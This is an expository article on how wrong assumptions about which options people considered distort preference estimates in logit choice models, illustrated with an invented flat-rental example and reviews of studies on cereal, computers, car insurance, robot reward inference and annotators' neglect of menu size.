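In the logit examples, each error multiplies the odds between two flats by a factor. This factor is 1 + (1 − s) / (sπ) for false inclusion and the ratio between the two mention rates for false exclusion. Comparing the factors shows roughly which error is the bigger concern, although the two errors can affect different pairs of flats.

Suppose an analyst is considering adding an option to everyone's choice set. The first two rows of this table use the earlier π of 0.31, and the last uses an assumed value of 0.5.

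| Option added to everyone's set | Share who really considered it | Factor from false inclusion | Mention rates that would do equal harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attractive flat picked from the week's listings | 7% | 44 | 80% and 2% |
| Park Road, if half noticed it | 50% | 4.2 | 80% and 19% |
| Staying put, for people whose lease allowed it | 80% | 1.5 | 80% and 53% |

Adding every option on the market to a person's choice set usually distorts the inferred preferences more than leaving out options the person considered, because most people have never seen most of the market, and mention rates as far apart as 80% and 2% would be extreme. But leaving out an option that nearly everyone considers, such as staying put, could easily do more harm than including it for everyone. People who moved probably have different reasons to mention that option than people who stayed.

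Surveys that let people answer "no purchase" can have a similar problem. Someone who gives that answer may be planning to buy a product that isn't on the list. The *DeShazo Tourism Infrastructure Survey* page reports that researchers who overlook such products can noticeably misjudge how much people would gain from the listed ones.

In research on reward inference, Freedman and colleagues seem to give the opposite advice, suggesting that a robot should err towards assuming a large choice set. In their simulations, a person picks the best route they know of across a grid containing patches of lava, and a robot tries to infer what the person wants from that route. When the best route was in both the person's set and the robot's, adding more routes to the robot's set helped slightly on average.

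If the person already had the best route, they would have turned down the extra routes anyway, so the robot correctly infers that they preferred their own. Similarly, an analyst can add a noisy flat at £950 and correctly conclude that people prefer Mill Street, even if nobody had heard of the noisy flat. The logit model will exaggerate the strength of that preference but get its direction right. Park Road is different because most people would have taken it if they had noticed it.

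Freedman and colleagues found the worst results when the robot's set contained a better route the person didn't have and lacked some of the routes the person did have. In one case, the person had only two routes, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contained the chosen route and several shorter ones with less lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked lava and long journeys.

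The same thing can happen with flats. Suppose a writer weighed Mill Street against a quiet basement at £1,000 a month, took Mill Street, and never saw Park Road.

| Quiet flats in the analyst's set | What the choice of Mill Street suggests about rent |
|---|---|
| Mill Street and the basement (correct) | the writer prefers lower rent |
| Mill Street, the basement and Park Road | nothing, because the writer took the middle one |
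| Mill Street and Park Road | the writer prefers higher rent |

Once the analyst has wrongly added Park Road, leaving out the basement distorts the inferred preferences further. Freedman and colleagues' advice therefore makes sense for an analyst who can't avoid some false inclusions, since a larger set is more likely to contain the options the person actually turned down. It doesn't justify adding attractive options that the person probably never saw.

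### Why more data doesn't solve the problem

Given the shares calculated earlier, the analyst's 95% confidence interval for β would run from about −0.87 to −0.01 with 100 people and from −0.48 to −0.40 with 10,000. The true value is 1, so the extra data only make the analyst more confident in a wrong answer. Likewise, collecting more accounts from writers with the same habits brings the log odds closer to 2.19.

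In *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, Guevara (2026) runs a simulation that builds each person's choice set from their past choices. When the options' features changed between choices, which breaks the uniform conditioning property, the inferred preferences were biased, and increasing the sample from 1,000 people to 121,000 did not remove the bias.

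Molinari distinguishes the uncertainty that comes from a limited sample from the question of what unlimited data could show. The shares of 0.536, 0.120 and 0.345 could come either from people who dislike rent and often overlook Park Road or from people who see every option and like paying rent. Barseghyan and colleagues show that this ambiguity usually remains unless the analyst makes strong assumptions about how people form choice sets.

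Seeing how people choose at other rents could show that the analyst's simple formula for utility was wrong, but not necessarily why. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, prove that if prices and incomes don't affect which options people consider, then for any model in which people overlook some options, there is another in which they consider everything and make exactly the same choices at every price and income. The second model replaces each person who never saw Park Road with one who saw it and would refuse it at any rent, and choices alone can't distinguish the two.

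The exception is when everyone who notices an option would take it at a low enough price. In the example, 99.9% of the people who noticed Park Road would take it at £200 a month, but its overall share would still be only about 50%. An analyst could conclude that the other half hadn't noticed it. But the analyst would have to assume that everyone would take the flat if the rent were low enough, and that people would be no more likely to notice a quiet flat at £200 than at £800.

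Bhattacharya and Martin also show that a researcher can work out how much money would compensate people for a rise in prices without knowing which options they considered. The researcher only needs to know how people's choices vary with prices and income, as long as price changes don't affect which options they consider. This could help a government planning a tax on rents, but it is less useful to someone reading posts about one week's flats, because each flat was advertised at only one rent.

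## How large is the distortion in studies that measured it?

The errors in the flat example were large partly because the rents and tastes were invented. Researchers have estimated the effect of a wrong choice set from real purchases of cereal, computers and insurance, and from simulations of a robot that learns by watching a person. None of these studies used narrative text, and nobody seems to have measured the effect in reviews or forum posts.

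The mechanism should carry over to text, but the size of the distortion may not. The purchase studies mostly measure false inclusion, because the usual mistake with shopping data is to assume that every buyer considered everything on sale. They hardly test false exclusion, which is the more likely error for an analyst who uses only the flats named in a post.

The purchase studies also lack a record of what each buyer considered. They compare an estimate that assumes buyers considered every option with one that infers which options they considered, so the gap between the two measures the distortion only if the second estimate is right. The researchers know the true answer only in the simulations.

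### Breakfast cereal

*Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2019) uses three consecutive cereal purchases by each of 47,509 American households between 2016 and 2018. It sorts the cereals into five brand groups and the households into 34 markets.

Their method uses repeated purchases by the same household. Suppose every household in a market considers all five groups and has a 30% chance of buying Kellogg each time. Then 2.7% of households should buy Kellogg three times running. If 10% do, they infer that some households have smaller sets. They assume that a household's set stays the same over the three trips, that its choices from that set are otherwise independent, and that each market contains at most five different sets.

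By this method, about 40% of households considered all five groups and about 16% considered only one. In one large market, the estimated shares changed a great deal:

| Brand group | Share if everyone considered all five | Share among households estimated to consider all five |
|---|---|---|
| Kellogg | 0.293 | 0.097 |
| General Mills | 0.269 | 0.219 |
| Store brands | 0.207 | 0.123 |
| Other brands | 0.169 | 0.497 |
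| Quaker | 0.062 | 0.064 |

Kellogg falls from first place to fourth, and the "other brands" group rises from 0.169 to 0.497. In their discussion, Aguiar and Kashaev attribute the largest change to Kellogg in a different market, but the shares they list show it in this one. This market is an outlier, since no share moved by more than about six percentage points in the three other large markets where a comparison is possible.

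The last column also describes only some of the households. Households that consider every brand may have different tastes from those that don't, so part of the change could be a real difference between groups rather than a corrected error.

An analyst using this method also can't easily distinguish loyalty from inattention. A household that knows all five groups but loves General Mills will buy it every time, just like a household that never looks at anything else. The first household has rejected the other brands on their merits, so an analyst who removes them from its choice set makes a false exclusion.

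The method also needs a lot of data. In simulations with 2,000 households and sets of very different sizes, it recovered all five sets in only 29% of runs, though on average it recovered more than four of the five. The real markets averaged about 1,400 households.

Aguiar and Kashaev also estimated how strongly price affects choices. The coefficient was −16.11 when they assumed that everyone considered everything. It was −5.84 for households that considered all five groups and −56.46 for those that considered all but Quaker. Households that ignore Quaker seem unlikely to care nearly ten times as much about price, so some of that gap is probably estimation error. Still, −16.11 is a poor estimate for either group.

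### Personal computers

In the late 1990s, the 15 largest computer makers introduced about 200 new products a year in the United States, so few buyers could have known about them all. Goeree (2008), *Limited Information and Advertising in the U.S. Personal Computer Industry*, jointly estimated which computers buyers knew about and what they wanted. It used data on 723 models sold to American homes between 1996 and 1998, firms' advertising spending, and a survey of households' media habits and computer purchases.

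In Goeree's model, a household is more likely to know of a computer if the computer has been on sale longer, or if its maker advertises it heavily in media that the household follows. The household then chooses among the computers it knows of. For comparison, Goeree also estimated a standard model in which every household knows of every computer.

| | Limited knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
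| Median margin over production cost, as a share of price | 15% | 5% |
| Fall in sales of one Compaq Presario line after a 1% price rise | 3.5% | 29.5% |

Assuming that buyers knew about every computer on sale made them seem far too ready to switch. Goeree explains this with an example in which three firms sell identical computers, and each firm is the only one its group of buyers has heard of. Each firm can therefore charge a monopolist's price. An analyst who assumes that everyone knows all three computers sees people choosing apparently at random among identical products, and concludes that a slightly lower price would win most of them over.

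Much of this gap may have nothing to do with tastes. Someone who knows of only two computers has one other to switch to, however much they care about price. A clearer example of misestimated preferences is Apple's PowerBook G3, a laptop that reviewers praised for its speed and design. It sold few units, partly because it had been on the market for only five months. In the full-knowledge model, these low sales led to a low estimate of the laptop's quality beyond what the data record. The estimate was significantly higher in the limited-knowledge model, where some of the low sales could be due to people not having heard of the laptop.

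The true margins are unknown because Goeree inferred firms' costs from the same models. The limited-knowledge model also failed an overall statistical test. Goeree considers this unsurprising because the model is simplified and the sample is large.

A more serious doubt is whether advertising informs people or persuades them. Goeree's main model assumes that it only informs, but Draganska and Klapper found that it did both. Goeree also tested a model in which everyone knows every computer and advertising makes people like the advertised ones more. With unrecorded quality set to zero, the two models predicted the main firms' market shares about equally well. If advertising persuades, some of the effect that the main model attributes to awareness is due to preference.

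### Car insurance

Insurance is a closer parallel to the flats. Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle (2021), in *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration*, studied 7,736 American households that bought car insurance. For collision cover, each household chose how much of any loss it would pay itself (the deductible): $100, $200, $250, $500 or $1,000. A lower deductible gives more protection but has a higher premium.

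The researchers estimated that every household considered the $1,000 deductible and 92% considered the $500 one. Households seldom considered the $250 deductible, although it would have suited more of them than any other deductible. When the researchers instead assumed that nearly every household considered every deductible, their estimate of average risk aversion fell by about a third.

A person with the higher level of risk aversion would pay $431 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000, while a person with the lower level would pay $300. The expected loss is $100, so the extra amount paid for certainty falls from $331 to $200.

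The error has the same cause as the one with Park Road. The deductibles people overlooked were mostly low, so an analyst who counts them as rejected concludes that people don't much want protection.

Unusually, these data contain signs that the assumption of full consideration is wrong. Some households chose the $200 deductible even though, at the insurer's prices, at least one of the $100 and $250 deductibles would have been better for nearly every household, whatever its attitude to risk.

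In *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare*, Barseghyan and Molinari (2023) found another sign in the same households' cover for theft, fire and similar damage. Almost no household chose a higher deductible for this cover than for collisions, a pattern that a model with limited consideration can explain but standard models with full consideration can't. A single post about a flat probably can't offer this test, because it reports one choice at one set of prices.

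### Simulated robots

The peanut shopper who noticed only the expensive packet was an invented example. To measure how much harm such mistakes can do, Freedman and colleagues ran their lava simulations on four 20-by-20 grids, each with a goal in one corner. The robot was given the value of the goal and used a logit model to infer the person's preferences about lava and time spent on the grid from the route they took. It then planned its own route.

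The researchers measured regret, or how much worse the robot's route was, by the person's true values, than the route it would have planned knowing the person's choice set. Reaching the goal was worth 2 points. They sorted the mistakes into five classes and ran each class 24 times, with six random pairs of choice sets on each grid.

| Who had the best route? | Robot's assumed set | Mean regret | Highest regret |
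|---|---|---|---|
| Both | too small | 0.04 | not listed |
| Both | too large | −0.04 | not listed |
| Both | partly overlapping | −0.001 | 1.17 |
| Only the robot's set | too large | 0.23 | 1.64 |
| Only the robot's set | partly overlapping | 2.06 | 24.73 |

Median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong choice set often made no difference to the robot's performance. The robot could still have learned the wrong values, since it could misjudge how much the person disliked lava and choose an equally good route. For an analyst estimating how much a writer values quiet, the same kind of misjudgment would make the estimate wrong.

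The last class was much worse on average, but one run accounts for half of its mean. With only 24 runs, the figure of 2.06 is imprecise. The finding that some mistakes are occasionally catastrophic is more reliable, because the robot can infer the opposite of what the person wants.

Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic mistake on a fifth grid. The person assumed that a route had to end at the goal, so they considered only routes that did and chose a long one that crossed some lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. Adding that one route led to a regret of 0.666, a third of the value of reaching the goal.

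This is the simulated result most relevant to text. The person never rejected the lava-free route, because they understood the task in a way that kept them from considering it. Similarly, a writer who sets out to find a new flat may never think of soundproofing the old one. An analyst who adds soundproofing to the writer's options will conclude that the writer preferred to move rather than soundproof.

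### Why the errors may not cancel out

The first two rows of the table mirror each other, and Freedman and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why. Let R(C, c) be the reward the robot earns if it sees the person choose c, assumes that they chose from the set C, and acts on what it infers. If the true set is X and the robot assumes Y, its regret is

R(X, c) − R(Y, c).

If the true set is Y and the robot assumes X, its regret is

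R(Y, c) − R(X, c).

If every mistake is exactly as likely as its reverse, and the person would choose the same option from either set, the regrets cancel and the expected regret is zero. Some wrong sets must therefore help. For example, a robot that wrongly thinks the person turned down several terrible routes may become more confident that the person dislikes lava, which happens to be true.

Mistakes about narrative text are unlikely to balance in this way. The earlier guesses about staying put were that 80% of writers considered it, 10% of those writers named it, and 5% of the others named it too. Out of 1,000 writers, 720 would have considered staying without mentioning it, and 10 would have mentioned it without considering it. An analyst who relied on the mentioned set would therefore make 72 times as many false exclusions as false inclusions.

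The requirement that the writer would make the same choice from either set also often fails. It fails if the analyst adds Park Road, which most people would have taken if they had seen it. Leaving out an option that the writer rejected doesn't violate the requirement, since the writer would still have chosen Mill Street.

The theorem also assumes that the choice sets are drawn independently of what the person wants. Writers may decide which flats to mention partly according to which one they took, which depends on their tastes. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random choice sets aren't realistic. Even if the errors canceled across thousands of writers, the analyst could still be badly wrong about any one of them.

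### Good predictions from wrong preferences

*Demand Estimation Under Uncertain Consideration Sets* (Jagabathula, Mitrofanov and Vulcano, 2024) compared standard choice models with models in which customers first form a consideration set and then choose from it. When the only data were sales records, modelling consideration improved predictions only if the records of what was on offer contained errors that differed between the data used to fit the model and the data used to test it.

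Suppose a letting website leaves up some flats that tenants have already taken. A standard model fitted to the spring listings will treat those flats as unpopular. If the website is just as slow to remove similar flats in autumn, the mistake does little harm to the model's autumn forecast. If it becomes much slower, or starts leaving up a different kind of flat, the forecast will be wrong.

In real data, Jagabathula and colleagues found that modelling which options customers considered improved long-term and warehouse-level sales forecasts. It helped much more on a car-sharing website, where customers considered only a small part of what was available. Looking for a flat online is probably more like using that website than shopping in a supermarket.

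Accurate forecasts of grocery purchases can reveal little about shoppers' tastes, because models that describe those tastes very differently can predict about equally well. Across 15 product categories, the random-choice model that Akchen and Mitrofanov tested had an average error of 0.166, compared with 0.186 for the ordinary logit model and 0.164 for a more flexible logit model that lets tastes vary between people. In the random-choice model, a shopper likes everything in their set equally and would rather buy nothing than choose anything outside it. In the flexible logit model, the shopper compares everything on the shelf and likes some products more than others.

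Such a disagreement can start to matter when conditions change. In the earlier example, where only half of the people noticed Park Road, the analyst's model matched every flat's share even though it implied that people like paying rent. It would also correctly predict the following week's shares if the flats, the rents and the chance of noticing Park Road stayed the same.

Suppose the agent raises the rent on the Park Road flat from £800 to £900. The analyst will predict that the flat's share will rise from 34% to 45%, having wrongly concluded that people prefer higher rents. In fact it will fall to 22%. If the agent instead keeps the rent at £800 and makes sure everyone sees the listing, the analyst will still predict 34%, but 69% of people will take the flat.

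## Can preferences be estimated when some considered options stay unknown?

The analyst who concluded that people like paying rent had assumed that everyone chose from the same three flats. A more cautious analyst can treat each person's choice set as unknown and average over the possibilities. Crawford and colleagues call this the most popular approach to the problem and trace it to a formula that the economist Charles Manski proposed in 1977:

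P(i) = Σ P(C) × P(i | C), where the sum runs over every set C that contains option i.

P(C) is the probability that a person considered exactly the options in C, and P(i | C) is the probability that they then chose i. In the earlier example, where half the people overlooked Park Road, Mill Street's share is 0.5 × 0.254 + 0.5 × 0.818 = 0.536.

That example has only two possible sets, but 30 flats can form more than a billion, and no dataset is large enough to estimate a separate probability for each. Researchers therefore often assume *independent consideration*, which means that noticing one option makes a person no more or less likely to notice another. If φ(j) is the probability that a person considers option j,

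P(C) = Π φ(j) × Π [1 − φ(k)], where j runs over the options in C and k over the options outside it.

With 30 flats, the analyst now has only 30 probabilities to estimate. But people often find flats in batches. Suppose half of them search one agent's website and have a 90% chance of noticing each of two flats there, while the other half have a 10% chance of hearing about each. Overall, 50% of people notice each flat. Independent consideration would then imply that 25% notice both, but 41% actually do.

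Chib and Shimizu (2025), in *Scalable Estimation of Multinomial Response Models with Random Consideration Sets*, avoid this problem by dividing people into groups and assuming independence only within each group. With enough groups, the model can reproduce any pattern of consideration sets. In the example, two groups are enough.

### Why choices alone aren't enough

An analyst can't use Manski's formula to infer both choice sets and tastes from market shares alone. Three flats give only two independent market shares, but they can form seven non-empty choice sets, which leaves six independent probabilities to estimate in addition to tastes.

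Knowing people's tastes and assuming independent consideration may still not be enough. Suppose one of two flats is so much better that people take it whenever they have considered it, and that 20% of the people who take a flat take the worse one. Both of these explanations fit:

| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the better flat | 50% | 80% |
| Consider the worse flat | 25% | 100% |
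| Take the better flat | 50% | 80% |
| Take the worse flat | 12.5% | 20% |
| Consider neither | 37.5% | 0% |

Knowing how many people took neither flat would settle the matter. But people who found nothing don't write posts about their new home.

In *Bounding Consideration Probabilities in Consider-Then-Choose Ranking Models*, Aoki-Sherwood, Bregou and colleagues (2024) proved that having people rank their top few options, instead of naming only one, doesn't always reveal how likely they were to consider each option. For any number of options and any ranking length, some tastes produce exactly the same rankings under different consideration probabilities. The proof uses options that people always or never prefer, so an analyst might still recover the probabilities when tastes are more ordinary.

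Strong assumptions about tastes can help. Suppose everyone ranks the options in the same order and has the same chance of considering each one. If 60% of people take the best option, that chance must be 60%, and another 24% should take the second best. Dardanoni, Manzini and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring Cognitive Heterogeneity from Aggregate Choices*, prove that market shares can also reveal much about how consideration varies between people, as long as everyone has the same tastes. Renters, however, don't all rank flats in the same order. The method can also fail when options tie. In one of the paper's examples, the second and third of four options are equally good, and the shares no longer show how many people considered two, three or four options.

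### What rankings can narrow down

If people would prefer option i to option j after considering both, but j appears among their top choices more often, they must be considering j more often. Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues turn this into a limit. Let p be the probability that a person considers an option, and let r be how often i appears among the top choices divided by how often j does. If r is at most 1, then

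p(i) / [1 − p(i)] ≤ r × p(j) / [1 − p(j)].

In the example, people prefer Park Road to Mill Street, but Park Road's share is 0.345 and Mill Street's is 0.536, so r is 0.64. If 80% of people considered Mill Street, at most 72% considered Park Road. The formula gives no useful limit if everyone considered Mill Street.

Without a figure like that 80%, the analyst needs to assume a minimum for the average number of options people consider. Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues tried this on a survey of about 2,900 Americans, who rated how much ten randomly chosen states had contributed to the country's history and also named the top three states from memory. The researchers estimated tastes from the ratings, for which the survey supplied the list of states, and then used the top-three answers to study which states came to mind.

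The researchers assumed that people considered at least 15 states on average, though they don't claim that 15 is the right number. Under that assumption, the chance of considering Massachusetts or Virginia was at least 59%, while the chance of considering Missouri was at most 11%. Washington also did well, possibly because some participants confused the state with the capital.

In a similar study, researchers could show one group of renters a fixed list of flats to measure their tastes, then use those tastes to interpret posts by similar renters. This would work only if people judge flats on a list the same way they judge flats they found themselves.

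### Changes that affect only attention

Sometimes an analyst can find something that changes what people notice without changing what they want. Suppose a letting website puts Park Road at the top of the page for a random half of its visitors, and everyone in that half notices it. In this group, 69.0% take Park Road and 25.4% take Mill Street. The log odds of Mill Street against Park Road are −1, which gives the correct β of 1.

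A weaker change, which leaves some visitors unaware of the listing, is less useful. If moving the listing to the top raises the share of visitors who notice it from 20% to 80%, four times as many people will take the Park Road flat. But the same number would take it before and after the move if the share who noticed it had risen from 25% to 100% and people liked the flat less. The analyst needs a case where everyone notices the flat, or some other way to determine what share of visitors noticed it.

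Abaluck and Adams-Prassl explain in *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose* that recovering both consideration and tastes in this way generally takes one variable that affects only consideration and another that affects only utility, and both are hard to find. A listing's position on the page may affect utility too, because visitors may treat the top listing as a recommendation, just as advertising can persuade as well as inform. Price, which some researchers assume affects only utility, may also affect consideration, because people may look harder at an option they expect to be cheap. Posts also rarely mention where a listing appeared on the page, so the analyst would need the website's records.

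### Uneven responses to rent

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl developed a method that works even if every variable affects both consideration and utility. In standard models, where everyone considers every option, raising the price of A moves as many people to B as an equal increase in the price of B moves to A. In the logit model, both effects equal β × s(A) × s(B), where β is the strength of people's response to price and s is an option's share. If prices also change which options people consider, the two effects can differ.

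Suppose tenants either renew their lease without looking around or consider every flat available, and are more likely to look around when their current rent rises. For a small rise in that rent, the proportional change in the probability of looking is

[effect of the current rent on s(j) − effect of flat j's rent on the share who stay] / s(j).

Suppose 10% of tenants move to Mill Street. Raising all tenants' current rent by £10 increases this share by 0.6 percentage points, to 10.6%, while raising the rent on Mill Street by £10 increases the share who stay by 0.2 points. The 0.4-point difference is 4% of Mill Street's share, so the higher current rent made tenants 4% more likely to look around, for example by raising the probability from 50% to 52%. To find the probability itself, the analyst can assume that everyone would look around if their rent rose far enough.

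Abaluck and Adams-Prassl applied their method to Medicare Part D, the American prescription drug insurance programme, where more than 90% of members stay in the same plan each year. Moving members automatically to a cheaper plan could help if they stay because they never look at other plans, but could make them worse off if they stay because changing plans is a nuisance. The researchers found a lot of inattention, but also that getting used to a new plan was a substantial burden. They estimated that moving everyone would bring negligible benefits on average, while moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring large ones.

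Bhattacharya and Martin show that uneven responses don't always mean people overlooked an option. Suppose everyone considers every flat, but money left over after rent is worth 50% more to people on Mill Street, perhaps because there is more to spend it on nearby. Raising the rent on Mill Street will then move 1.5 times as many people to the station flat as the same increase at the station flat would move to Mill Street. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl rule this out by assuming that people value money equally whichever option they choose.

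Finding even responses doesn't prove that people considered every option. If half of renters overlook Park Road whatever its rent, the responses in the logit example are still even. The method also needs choices at different rents, which the posts lack.

### Using past choices

Crawford and colleagues describe a way to estimate tastes without working out the whole consideration set. It uses options a person has chosen on other occasions, since they must have considered those at least once.

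Suppose a student rents a flat on Mill Street one year and one by the station the next, and considers the same flats both times. The Mill Street flat costs £900 a month in the first year and £950 in the second, while the station flat costs £750 and then £700. The analyst compares the student's actual sequence with the reverse, station first and then Mill Street. Under the logit formula, the probabilities of the two sequences have the same denominator, which cancels in their ratio, so the analyst doesn't need to know which other flats the student considered. The monthly rents in the reverse sequence add up to £100 more, so the odds of the actual sequence are exp(β) to 1, where β is the weight the student puts on saving £100 a month. If β is 1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1.

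We could use data on many such students to estimate how much they dislike rent, but not how much they like quiet, because both sequences include one year in a quiet flat and so γ cancels too. The comparison also fails if some students discovered the station flat only in the second year.

A simpler version treats all the options a person has chosen as their consideration set. Guevara tested this on 1,000 simulated people who each considered 10 of 100 options. Assuming that they considered all 100 made the estimated ratio between two tastes 32% too high. When the options' features stayed the same, using the current choice and five earlier ones reduced the error to 4.6%, which could have been due to chance.

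When the features changed between choices, the ratio was 13% too low. With 40 earlier choices, that error shrank to 1%, because by then three quarters of the simulated people had chosen every option in their set at least once. This might work for bus journeys or groceries, but few people move house often enough to provide that many choices.

### Assuming only a minimum number of options

Barseghyan and colleagues assume only that everyone considered at least a certain number of options. Their method allows people to overlook the rest for any reason, including reasons related to their tastes, but it usually gives a range of possible preferences instead of a single estimate.

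If everyone considered at least two of the three flats, nobody took the one they liked least. Since 53.6% of people took Mill Street, at most 46.4% can have liked it least. The corresponding limits are 65.5% for Park Road and 88.0% for the station flat. These limits are too loose to show whether people dislike rent.

The method can still be informative with better data. Barseghyan and colleagues applied it to car insurance and found that households' choices could be explained only if more than three in four households had considered just some of the available deductibles.

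If an analyst can't rule out that everyone considered only one option, the analyst can't learn anything about preferences from their choices. Text can help by providing evidence of whether a writer considered more than one. For example, "cheaper but noisy" is good evidence that the writer considered at least two flats. The fire officers, by contrast, usually reported thinking of only one course of action.

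### Adding what the writer mentions

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl recommend treating eye movements and search rankings as clues to what people considered, not as the consideration set itself. A mention in a post is another such clue. If M is the set of options the text names, an analyst can extend Manski's formula to

P(i, M) = Σ P(C) × P(i | C) × P(M | C, i).

The last term contains the mention rates. It includes i because the options people name may depend on the one they took.

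Suppose the analyst starts with a 50% chance that the writer considered Park Road. As before, the probability of choosing Mill Street is 0.254 for people who considered Park Road and 0.818 for those who didn't, and 30% and 5% of them respectively would name Park Road. For 1,000 writers, this gives:

| | Considered Park Road | Didn't consider it |
|---|---|---|
| All writers | 500 | 500 |
| Took Mill Street | 127 | 409 |
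| Took Mill Street and didn't name Park Road | 89 | 389 |

In the last row, 89 of the 478 writers (about 19%) considered Park Road. Most of the drop from 50% comes from the writer's choice, which lowers the probability that they considered Park Road to 24% before the analyst accounts for the fact that they didn't name it. If the writer had named Park Road, the probability would be 65%.

This calculation is circular, however, because the figures 0.254 and 0.818 depend on assuming that β is 1 and γ is 3. An analyst who believed the earlier wrong estimates, in which people like paying rent, would replace 0.254 with 0.536 and get a probability of 33%.

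### Estimating tastes and consideration together

An analyst with many posts can deal with the circularity by using the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between two steps. The first uses the current estimate of tastes to calculate the probability that each writer considered Park Road. The second re-estimates tastes and the overall share of writers who considered Park Road, counting a writer with a 19% probability as 0.19 of a person who considered it and 0.81 of a person who didn't. The analyst repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

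This example has 1,000 writers and starts from the wrong estimates. The analyst knows the mention rates and knows that everyone considered the other two flats.

| Rounds completed | β | γ | Value of quiet per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.44 | 0.84 | meaningless, since β is negative |
| 1 | 0.53 | 2.30 | £430 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 2.74 | £331 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 3.00 | £300 |

It reaches the right answer because the mentions contain information that the choices lack. About 10.9% of the people who took Mill Street name Park Road. If all of them had considered Park Road, 30% would name it, and if none had, 5% would. So about 24% of them, or 127 people, must have considered it. Another 345 people took Park Road, and the log odds of 127 against 345 are −1.

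With real data, the analyst would have to estimate consideration of every flat, not just one. Chib and Shimizu did this for weekly purchases of 101 cereal brands, which can form about 2.5 × 10^30 sets. Their program repeatedly draws a plausible consideration set for each household given the current estimate of tastes, then draws plausible tastes given those sets. It can ignore any set that lacks a brand the household bought, which rules out most sets. The spread of the draws shows how uncertain the estimates are.

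The method relies on repeated purchases and assumes that each household's consideration set stays the same from week to week. A writer who describes only one move provides much less data, so the results depend heavily on the mention rates.

### When to report a range or no estimate

Since the analyst can't be sure which options people considered, they should repeat the estimate under several plausible assumptions, a practice called sensitivity analysis. In their study of chocolate purchases, Crawford and colleagues estimated a price coefficient of −1.740 when they assumed that shoppers considered every product, −0.600 when they counted only products each shopper had bought in the previous 12 months, and −0.578 when they used 11 months.

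The fall from −1.740 to −0.600 doesn't necessarily mean shoppers care less about price. In Guevara's simulation, using small sets shrank all the coefficients together. One coefficient with a true value of 0.5 was estimated at 0.185, even though its ratio to another coefficient was nearly right.

Comparing values in money avoids this problem because a money value is a ratio of coefficients. When Crawford and colleagues assumed that shoppers considered every product, a typical increase in advertising appeared to add 52.5 pence to the value of a chocolate bar, compared with 25.9 pence when they used the 12-month sets. Both results suggest that advertising made the bars more attractive, but reporting the effect honestly would mean giving both figures.

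The mention rates need the same treatment. This table shows the monthly value of quiet that the 1,000 writers' posts would imply under different assumptions. The correct rates are 30% and 5%.

| Assumed share who name Park Road without having considered it | 20% of those who considered it name it | 30% name it | 50% name it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | £1,061 | £413 | £289 |
| 5% | £457 | £300 | £244 |
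| 10% | £227 | £207 | £195 |

If the analyst can't rule out any of these rates, they should report a range of £195 to £1,061. An average would hide how much the answer depends on rates that nobody has measured. The range is wide, but every estimate in it implies that people dislike rent and would pay more than £150 a month for quiet.

The analyst should report no estimate if the plausible assumptions lead to opposite answers to their question. The same applies if people might be equally likely to name Park Road whether or not they considered it, because mentions would then be uninformative. Assumptions can also contradict the data. If the analyst assumes that 15% of people who hadn't considered Park Road would name it, and 30% of those who had, then at least 15% of the people who took Mill Street should name it. Only 10.9% do, so at least one of the assumed rates must be wrong.

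A range of estimates may be enough to answer some questions, even when consideration sets change. Bhattacharya and Martin study people who stop considering options as prices rise, as happens when someone filters out flats above £900. In this case, their formula for the money needed to compensate people for a price rise gives only one bound. To get the other bound, the analyst needs an upper limit on the share of people whose consideration sets shrink.

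The analyst shouldn't report a value for quiet from the original post about Mill Street alone, because the estimate depends on whether the writer also considered Park Road. But if the writer did consider the station flat, the analyst can say that Mill Street's advantages over it were together worth at least £150 a month to the writer.

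## Do human and machine readers allow for the options behind a choice?

Researchers with thousands of posts usually ask annotators, or increasingly language models, how much each writer likes Mill Street or cares about quiet. But these readers can have the full list of flats a writer considered and still not use it when they answer.

Hu, Moon and VanEpps (2026), in *Choice Set Size Neglect in Predicting Others' Preferences*, found this kind of neglect in six preregistered experiments with 10,092 American adults. According to Hu's business school, Chicago Booth, the first experiment used a menu with either two or six side dishes. Some participants chose a dish and rated how much they liked it. Others saw somebody else's choice and predicted how much that person would like it.

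People who chose from six dishes liked their choice more, because a longer menu is more likely to include something a person loves. Observers underestimated this effect. *Choice Context Matters* (Misbach, 2026), a summary from VanEpps's university, reports that observers treated a choice from two options much the same as a choice from six.

Under the logit model, if flats look equally good beforehand, the best of six is worth on average ln(6/2), or 1.10, more units of utility than the best of two. At the earlier rate of £100 per unit, this suggests that an annotator could miss a difference of £110 a month.

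Observers made better predictions when they considered several menu sizes at once, when the researchers described the decision as a ranking instead of a choice, or when they had to recall the size of the menu first. Hu and colleagues therefore think that people understand why the menu matters but usually don't think about it.

### When people do allow for the options

An earlier experiment shows how well people can allow for the options behind a choice when those options are hard to overlook. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, gave each of 43 students 47 cards. Each card showed the bags of sweets that somebody could have taken and the bag they took, which always contained a sweet called X. The students sorted the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X.

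The researchers compared the students' order with a model that combines the logit formula with Bayes' rule. In a simplified example from the paper, each sweet has a utility of 1 or 2, and there is a 40% chance that a person values X at 2. Seeing what the person took changes that probability:

| Bag taken | Bags passed up | Probability that the person values X at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X and A | X and B | 40% |
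| X and A | B | 45% |
| X | A | 51% |
| X | A, and another with B | 56% |

The person takes the same bag in the top two rows, and the same bag in the bottom two, so only the unchosen bags differ within each pair. The choice in the top row gives no information about X because both bags contain it.

The full model's ranking of the 47 choices correlated with the students' average ranking at 0.98. For a second group of 42 students, the researchers replaced the sweets with electric shocks, and the students judged how well the person tolerated shock X. The correlation for this group was 0.90, and its students agreed less with one another than the first group did.

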